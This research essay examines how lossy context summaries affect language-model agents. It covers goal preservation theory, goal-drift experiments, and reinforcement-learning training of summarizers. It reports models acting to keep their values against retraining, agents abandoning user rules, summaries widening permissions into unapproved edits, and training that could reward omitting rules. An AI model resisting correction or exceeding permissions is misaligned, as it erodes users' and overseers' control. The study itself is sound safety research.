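The argument assumes an agent that consistently ranks futures by one goal. Omohundro expects advanced systems to become more like this, because others can exploit an agent with inconsistent preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying to travel in a circle. Today's language model agents get their goals from both training and text, and it is unclear how closely they fit the assumption.

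Goal-content integrity is part of the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) examines objections to the theory, including ones based on moral realism and the messiness of human motives, and finds them far from conclusive. Human motives do show that goal preservation has exceptions. Bostrom accepts that people often let their values drift, and that someone may choose to have a child while expecting to value the child in a way they don't yet. An agent might also adopt a new final goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it.

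An agent may have only a weak reason to protect its goal. An agent one step from finishing, for example, loses almost nothing if its goal changes afterwards. Once a summary has changed the goal, the agent judges by the new goal and has no reason to restore the old one. Any resistance therefore has to come before the summary, so the third premise, foresight, is essential.

Current models seem to have little of this foresight. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* let models decide when to compact their own context. Given only a compaction tool, some models used it at unhelpful moments and others hardly used it. They did much better when also given a short set of rules for recognizing a good moment, such as the end of a subtask. With these rules, accuracy on competition mathematics was up to 18.1 percentage points higher than without compaction.

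A badly timed summary can turn a right answer into a wrong one. When the small model Qwen3-4B compacted on a fixed schedule, this happened 1,009 times, while a summary turned a wrong answer into a right one 1,486 times. A model that needs help to recognize this ordinary risk probably wouldn't anticipate a subtle change to its goal. The experiments didn't test that directly, since the original question always stayed in the context.

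### The choice between stopping and compacting

Even an agent that foresees the risk can't refuse compaction and carry on, because its next request will fail once the context is full. If it refuses, it has to stop with whatever it has done.

Let stopping now achieve the goal with probability 0.4. If the agent compacts and its goal survives, it achieves the goal with probability 0.9, a figure that already allows for the memories it will lose. The goal survives 95% of the time. As a pessimistic assumption, let the agent never achieve its original goal if the summary changes it. Compacting then succeeds with probability

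0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855

This is more than twice the chance from stopping. The agent would compact as long as its goal had more than about a 44% chance (0.4/0.9) of surviving, even if the goal was more likely to be lost than kept.

The agent would still prefer to remove the 5% risk. Keeping the goal exact raises its chance of success from 0.855 to 0.9, so it should be willing to give up as much as 4.5 percentage points elsewhere to do so. The table adds two ways to use a little extra effort or space. The agent can keep the goal exact but lose more of its history, which lowers its chance of success from 0.9 to 0.88 if the goal survives. Or it can keep more of its history, which raises that chance to 0.92, but leave the goal to the summarizer.

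| Choice | Chance that the goal survives | Chance of success if it does | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now | – | – | 0.400 |
| Compact as usual | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.855 |
| Compact and keep more history | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.874 |
| Compact and keep the goal exact | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.880 |

The agent should therefore accept losing episodes to protect its goal. Copying the goal into a file before compaction would usually be enough.

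Protecting the goal matters more in a long session. If each compaction has an independent 5% chance of changing the goal, and the agent must go through 16 compactions to finish, its chance of success is 0.95¹⁶ × 0.9, or just under 0.4. Stopping at the start would be slightly better. If the agent kept an exact copy of the goal, its chance of success would still be 0.9.

The calculation so far treats a changed goal as no worse than failure, but it could be much worse, as it would be if Omohundro's book-loving agent started burning books. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the agent should stop now if a changed goal would do more than about 9 times as much harm as success would do good, since (0.855 − 0.4)/0.05 = 9.1. As with the choice of loss function for a summary, a rare outcome can determine the best choice if it is bad enough.

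Bostrom and Omohundro both allow one exception that resembles lossy compression. An agent may have a reason to delete part of its utility function if that part takes a lot of storage and is unlikely to make a difference. Omohundro thought this would be rare. It might apply to a long and detailed set of values, but is very unlikely to apply to a short goal such as "stop duplicate charges at checkout".

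This reasoning predicts that an agent would resist changes to its goal but care less about keeping its memories intact. Bostrom similarly suggests that, for software that can copy itself and swap memories, keeping the same goals may be a key part of what survival means.

### What happens in goal drift experiments

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Technical Report*, using a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave an agent one of two goals, either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news articles and emails that pushed it towards the other goal but contained no instruction to switch. The drift score compared the agent's purchases with those in a run without this pressure. If the agent put 80% of its budget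 into stocks that suited its goal without pressure, but only 60% under pressure, the score was 0.2.

Across 20 runs per condition, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling them that the assigned goal was their only one greatly reduced drift. In a harder test, they were told to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no drift even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. In 240 runs with a goal switch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks, though it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones.

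The system prompt stayed in the context throughout, so none of these models had lost its goal. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most drift scores fell. When they kept the user messages but replaced the agent's actions with random text, drift rose with the number of examples. This suggests the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

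In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. They also had models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. In another test, they reversed the system prompt's goal partway through without announcing the change.

| Test | Followed the goal in the prompt | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| 30 steps under pressure | All the newer models | GPT-4o mini |
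| Taking over after GPT-4o mini drifted | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Goal reversed after 15 steps | GPT and Gemini models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | Qwen3-235B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning |

The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had intermediate results on the takeover test. They usually recognized the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Results also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, only Qwen3-235B drifted notably after a similar takeover.

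The reversal test is the closest to a summary that changes an agent's goal. An agent that guarded its goal should have objected, but the GPT and Gemini models immediately adopted the new goal. Qwen3-235B kept pursuing the old goal, but it also took up GPT-4o mini's drift. A tendency to continue whatever behavior is in its history would explain both results, so its persistence may not be goal preservation.

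If past behaviour in the context causes drift, compaction might help an agent keep its goal by removing the bad examples. It could also make drift worse by condensing them into a line such as "Strategy: buy low-emission stocks". Neither team tested summaries. Some of the history may also be worth keeping. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record than from its own, perhaps because Claude had kept reminding itself of the goal, but the difference was usually not statistically significant.

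An agent that drifts from its goal may not detect the change. At the end of the hardest test, Arike and colleagues asked the agents what goal they were following. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, but GPT-4o mini did in most runs. An agent that sincerely reports the wrong goal would probably put that goal in its summary too.

### The agent's own goal and the user's instructions

Goal-content integrity concerns the agent's own goal, which may differ from what its user has asked for. An agent that cared only about stopping the online shop's double charges would preserve that goal, but it would have no reason to preserve the rule about asking before it edits other billing files, since the rule only slows it down. If its goal were to do what the user wants, it would have a reason to keep both, along with the exact terms of the permission for `retry.py`. Summaries keep objectives better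 than rules, but a summarizer that favoured whatever was needed to continue would produce the same pattern.

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) studied a conflict of this kind in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. They gave coding agents a rule in `AGENTS.md`, then 12 programming tasks with code comments that argued against the rule. One rule favoured speed over repeated security checks. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini broke it in every run. The same model rarely broke the rule when it favoured security and the comments argued for speed. Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents more readily abandon rules that oppose their strongly held values. Those values differ between models, and Grok Code Fast 1 gave up a privacy rule when comments argued for more useful data.

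If such values count as the agent's own goals, losing the user's speed rule in a summary would leave the agent better off by its own standards, so it would have a reason to let that happen.

Models have sometimes acted to keep their present values when told that developers would retrain them. Those values are in the weights, which compaction can't change. Compaction can change only the goals a model gets from text, and in the reversal test several models gave up such a goal without resistance. Current agents therefore seem unlikely to resist lossy summaries, but they also can't be relied on to protect a user's goal from a bad summary.

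An agent that did reliably protect its goal would create a different problem. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a mistaken utility function. Similarly, the agent might keep a user's first request unchanged in every summary, even after the user had changed their mind. Keeping the goal in a file the user can edit, such as `AGENTS.md`, avoids both problems.

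## Whether the argument carries over from evolved memory to engineered summarizers

An agent can have good reasons to accept a lossy summary even if the losses themselves don't help it. Schacter's defence of human memory suggests a stronger claim, that the losses in summaries may be functional too, if human memory errors come from useful processes and compaction works under similar pressures. That depends on what "functional" means, and philosophers use the word in at least three senses.

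### Three senses of function

Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan developed the selected-effect account, in which a trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, so only pumping is the function. A heart too weak to pump still has that function, which is why doctors call it defective.

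In Robert Cummins's causal-role account, a part's function is what it contributes to some ability of the larger system, whatever its history. The function therefore depends on which ability one wants to explain. A heart's thumping, for example, adds nothing to circulation but helps a doctor make a diagnosis.

The third sense applies to artifacts and comes from the designer's intention. A kettle that leaks the first time anyone fills it is still for boiling water, because that is what its maker intended it for.

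Selection can happen through learning as well as evolution. Boyle and Brown (2024) note in *Why might animals remember?* that the brain mechanisms that specialize in reading acquired their function through learning. A summarizer could therefore have selected effects if developers trained it. But Boyle and Brown also warn against inferring what a trait was selected for from what it does now.

In the online-shop session, the summary turned permission to edit `retry.py` into permission to edit billing code in general. The three accounts treat compaction and this particular loss differently.

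| Sense of function | Compaction as a whole | The widened permission |
|---|---|---|
| Selected effect | Functional if the process spread because it let agents finish long tasks | Functional only if summaries spread *because* they widened permissions |
| Causal role | Functional, since it makes the next request fit | Saves a few tokens, and also helps to cause an unapproved edit |
| Designer's intention | Functional, since Pi's developers built it for this | A malfunction, since Pi's prompt asks for the user's constraints |

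The claim that compaction is functional is easy to defend in any of the three senses, but the claim that its losses are functional is much harder to defend.

### The transfer argument

The argument from people to agents has three premises:

1. Human memory errors come from processes that pay their way under certain limits.
2. Agents face similar limits.
3. Agents' losses come from similar processes.
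4. So agents' losses are functional.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if all the premises are true, because they would show only that the losses are by-products of a functional process, which is claim A applied to agents. That weaker conclusion would still be useful to developers, because they would have reason to expect some loss even in a system that works.

The first premise is reasonable in the causal-role sense, at least for misattribution, but less secure in the selected-effect sense. According to Boyle and Brown, nobody has conclusively established any evolutionary function for episodic memory. They leave open the possibility that it is itself a by-product of the ability to imagine the future.

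The second premise is true of the amount of text a model can attend to at once, but false of storage. The longest session described so far, Semenov and Dorofeev's run of 80 million tokens, would take up about 320 megabytes at four characters per token, which fits easily on a phone. People can also attend to only so much at once, but in John Anderson's analysis an unneeded memory stays in store until a cue makes it worth retrieving. The analogy therefore supports giving the agent a short context, but offers no reason to put the log out of its reach.

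The third premise has some support, since both people and summarizers use general knowledge to compress experience, and both lose track of sources. But people gain more from compression, because they can learn something new about the world when they join two episodes or extract a pattern from many. An agent's general knowledge, such as how payment systems usually handle a timeout, is mainly in its weights, and it keeps this knowledge whatever the summary leaves out. For planning, the agent needs the log for its particulars, such as this shop's 30-second timeout, and a summary tends to lose these.

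Losses in a summary are also easier to repair. A person usually has no record of an event to check a memory against, but a harness can compare a summary with the log before the agent continues. Errors often survive because checking seemed to require too many resources, even though it was possible.

An animal suffers the consequences of its own memory errors, but a summary that drops a rule may help the agent finish sooner while harming the user.

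The transfer argument therefore gives little reason to think that any particular loss of information is functional when a summarizer only follows a prompt. The argument is stronger for summarizers that developers have trained with reinforcement learning, because they have also been through a selection process. In this training, a model attempts tasks and its weights change to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

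### How training selects summaries

*RECAP* trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, both to do tasks and to summarize its own work. One round of training goes like this:

1. **Attempt.** The model makes eight separate attempts at a task, such as fixing a bug.
2. **Compaction.** Whenever an attempt fills 32,000 tokens, the model writes a summary and continues from it, up to three times.
3. **Task reward.** Each attempt scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The algorithm compares this with the average for the group. If two of the eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so before scaling the successes get +0.75 and the failures −0.25. Every token the model wrote gets its attempt's score, including the tokens in the summaries.
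4. **Behaviour reward.** The algorithm compares what the model did after each compaction with what it would probably have done given the text that the summary replaced. The bigger the difference, the lower the summary's reward.
5. **Update.** The weights change so that tokens with positive scores become more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

The model went through 150 such updates, each using several tasks. The measure in the fourth step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. For a choice between actions *a*, it is

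*D* = Σ *p*(*a* | summary) ln [*p*(*a* | summary) / *p*(*a* | history)]

Suppose the shop agent is about to edit a second billing file. With its full history, it would ask first with probability 0.9 and go ahead with probability 0.1. With a summary that has lost the rule, each probability is 0.5. Then

*D* = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51

If the summary had kept the rule and the probabilities were 0.88 and 0.12, *D* would be only 0.002. *RECAP* sums *D* over all tokens the model writes until the next compaction, multiplies the sum by a weight the researchers choose, and subtracts the result from the summary's reward. It also rewards later actions that the full history would have made more likely.

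The table shows the share of tasks the model solved. BrowseComp-Plus is a set of web-research questions.

| Training | Context | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32,000 tokens, with compaction | 40.7% | 45.8% |
| Task reward | 32,000 tokens, with compaction | 58.2% | 46.8% |
| Both rewards | 32,000 tokens, with compaction | 62.8% | 51.1% |
| None | 128,000 tokens, no compaction | 49.2% | 49.8% |
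| Task reward | 128,000 tokens, no compaction | 63.8% | 55.5% |

Training helped, but much of the gain came from acting better rather than summarizing better. When *RECAP* used the behaviour reward only for summaries, accuracy fell by 1.5 points on BrowseComp-Plus and rose by 1.1 on SWE-bench, compared with the task reward alone. Using it only for later actions raised accuracy by 2.1 and 0.3 points respectively, and the large gains appeared only when it was used for both.

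### Better summaries or better agents

In *ReSum* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the summarizer learned by imitating more than 9,000 examples with summaries from a larger model. Reinforcement learning then taught web-research agents to work from its summaries. Before the reinforcement learning, summaries raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 percentage points over stopping when the context was full. Reinforcement learning added another 8.2 points. The result is good evidence that agents can learn to use summaries, but the summarizer itself was never trained on the reward, so its way of summarizing was not selected by reward.

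*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest separation by training two models with compaction and varying whether the task reward applied to the summaries.

| Model and test | Untrained | Reward for actions only | Reward for actions and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 50.5% | 54.5% | 56.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 13.5% | 12.4% | 20.2% |
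| GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench Verified | 59.8% | 64.5% | 66.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 21.3% | 21.7% | 26.2% |

Rewarding the summaries added 4.5 to 7.8 points on Terminal-Bench but under 2 points on the SWE-bench sample of 200 problems, where results varied by up to 2.4 points between runs. This comparison is a better answer to Boyle and Brown's warning than any study of people could be, because Li and colleagues could remove the selection on summaries and train again, which nobody can do for selection on memory in human evolution.

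GLM-4.5-Air's summaries became longer and more detailed over training when the reward applied to them, and shorter when it didn't. If losing detail had been useful in itself, the reward should have made the summaries less detailed.

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, seems to have found the opposite with its model Composer. Cassano and Rush report in *Training Composer for longer horizons* that Composer's summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens after training. A carefully prompted alternative produced more than 5,000, partly because its prompt asked for nearly a dozen sections. Training also halved the error due to compaction on the company's own benchmark. The result shows that much of a long summary can be useless, and that a trained model can learn which parts. In one example, Composer was working on getting the game *Doom* to run on a simulated processor, and it summarized more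 than 100,000 tokens of work in about 1,000. The summary kept awkward details, including that the expected image file had never appeared.

Compaction seems to help in these experiments mainly by giving the agent more room. *RECAP* gave its compacted agent four windows of 32,000 tokens, about the same total as the single window of 128,000, and the agent with the single window did slightly better on web research and 4.4 points better on coding. Li and colleagues found that compaction beat a single window of 160,000 tokens, but their compacted agent had up to four windows of 80,000, or twice as much room. *RECAP*'s second reward takes the full history as its standard, so a summary would get the best possible score if the agent behaved exactly as it would have with the full history. This kind of training therefore selects summaries that limit the damage from lost information.

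The best candidate for a useful loss is the removal of distractions. In *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a model reads a long document in pieces of 5,000 tokens and rewrites a 1,024-token memory after each one. Unlike an agent's summarizer, it is given the question at the start, and the reward depends only on the final answer. After training on documents of up to 60,000 tokens, the larger of two models answered 80.5% of questions correctly with 7,000 tokens of text and 71.1% with 3.5 million. Without the training, accuracy fell substantially as the documents got longer. Discarding irrelevant text is plausibly a selected effect here, because keeping it in memory leaves less space for the answer.

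Even when the model has the question while it reads, it sometimes loses information needed for the answer. In one example, the question was where a singer's former employer had its headquarters. The model had already filled its memory with irrelevant notes when it read that Tata Consultancy Services was based in Mumbai. It added this at the end, where the length limit cut it off. Much later it read that the singer had worked for that company, but the location was no longer in its memory. A search of the original text for the company's name would have found the location.

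### Selection only for what the reward measures

The philosopher Elliott Sober used the example of a toy that sorts balls by size. If the smallest balls are all green, green balls end up at the bottom. This is selection *of* green balls but *for* smallness. Similarly, training can favour summaries that happen to drop a user's rule, even if the omission contributes nothing to their success.

Composer's training gives the final reward to every token in a chain of work and summaries, as *RECAP* does with its task reward. Suppose a summary omits the rule about billing files, and the agent edits a second file without asking and fixes the double charges. Training then makes the whole summary more likely, including the omission. The omission is a side effect that the reward did not penalize, so it has no function in the selected-effect sense.

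The reward could also select for the omission itself. Suppose an agent finishes 60% of its tasks when the summary keeps the rule and 62% when it doesn't, because it never has to wait for an answer. Suppose also that it breaks the rule in 8% of sessions with the rule in the summary and 37% without it, the rates of unapproved deletion in the inbox test. With a penalty *c* for each violation, where a finished task is worth 1, keeping the rule gets the higher reward if

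0.60 − 0.08*c* > 0.62 − 0.37*c*

This holds when *c* is above about 0.07, so a small penalty is enough. With no penalty, training favours the summary without the rule. If the rule matters in only one session in a hundred, the violation rates are a hundredth as large and the penalty has to be above about 7.

None of these training methods includes such a penalty. Li and colleagues deliberately did not reward summary quality separately, since a hand-designed measure might not reflect what the agent needs. A judge model still scored their trained summaries somewhat higher for preserving requirements and constraints, at 4.00 out of 5 compared with 3.67 for a model trained without compaction. That score combines rules with criteria that the tests check, so it doesn't show that rules outside the tests survive. A recurring fault in the weaker summaries was treating passing tests as proof that the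 work was complete when the code still broke an explicit requirement.

*RECAP*'s behaviour reward could do better, because it can penalize a lost rule even when the task succeeds. In the example above, it would penalize the summary that made the agent as likely to go ahead as to ask. But this works only if the rule becomes relevant before the next compaction and the agent would have obeyed it with the full history. *RECAP* did not measure whether agents obeyed such rules.

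Other rewards favor different summaries. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) trains a summarizer on how the work continues after each summary. It found that the summaries also improved on every quality measure it used, so accuracy was a by-product of training that never rewarded quality directly. *SUMONE* (2026) instead rewards a small summarizer for reconstruction, which should give some credit for information that the current task never uses. But a ten-word rule is a tiny part of a long history, so a summarizer could lose it and still reconstruct nearly everything else.

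### An experiment to separate the process from the loss

None of these results shows whether losing information is useful, because the researchers changed several things at once. Yu and colleagues came close when they compared their overwritten memory with a system that keeps the whole text and retrieves the eight passages most similar to the question. The passages totaled roughly 1,100 tokens, about the size of the memory. With 3.5 million tokens of text, the overwritten memory scored 71.1% and the retrieval system 64.8%. However, only the model with the overwritten memory had been trained with reinforcement learning, and it also read the whole document for each question. The retrieval system searched only once, which is a handicap when a question needs a second search based on what the first one finds.

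*ECHO* (2026) has a fairer design. It compares a rolling summary with notes that each point back to a particular earlier step, trains both, and gives each the same 32,000-token working context. But its main results measure accuracy and efficiency on web research, so they can't show whether either method loses rules.

A better experiment would give every agent the same model, tasks and total number of tokens, counting any spent on searches, and vary what it has after compaction:

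| Version | What the agent has |
|---|---|
| Recent messages | The latest part of the history, with no summary |
| Lossy | A summary, with the log deleted |
| Recoverable | The same summary, with a way to search the log |
| Restored | The same summary plus the relevant details it dropped |
| Padded | The same summary plus an equal amount of irrelevant text |

If summarizing is useful, the lossy version should beat the recent messages. If permanent loss is also useful, the lossy version should beat the recoverable one too. The last two versions test whether the missing details do harm, one by restoring them and the other by adding padding of the same length. If agents do worse with the restored details than with the padding, those details were misleading and losing them helped.

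Each agent should then attempt new tasks that share the old one's structure but use different names and files. If forgetting helps agents generalize, the lossy version should do best on these tasks. The experiment also needs a separate compliance score, because summaries can lose rules without lowering task scores. The user should state several rules early and later cancel a few, and agents should lose points for breaking current rules and for obeying canceled ones.

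The tasks must give agents frequent chances to break the rules. If one version led to violations in 30% of sessions and another in 15%, about 120 sessions of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the rates Salle and colleagues found when agents rebuilt programs, 0.6% and 0.3%, the same chance of detection would require about 7,800 observations of each.

A fair test of recoverable memory also has to account for agents' tendency not to search it. In half of the recoverable sessions, the harness could look up relevant log entries itself before any risky action. If only those sessions did better than the lossy ones, the problem would be that agents fail to search when they need to. Researchers could also run every version with two trained summarizers, one rewarded for finished tasks and the other for tasks finished without violations. If the second kept the rules in its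 summaries and finished just as many tasks, losing the rules would not have helped even the agent.
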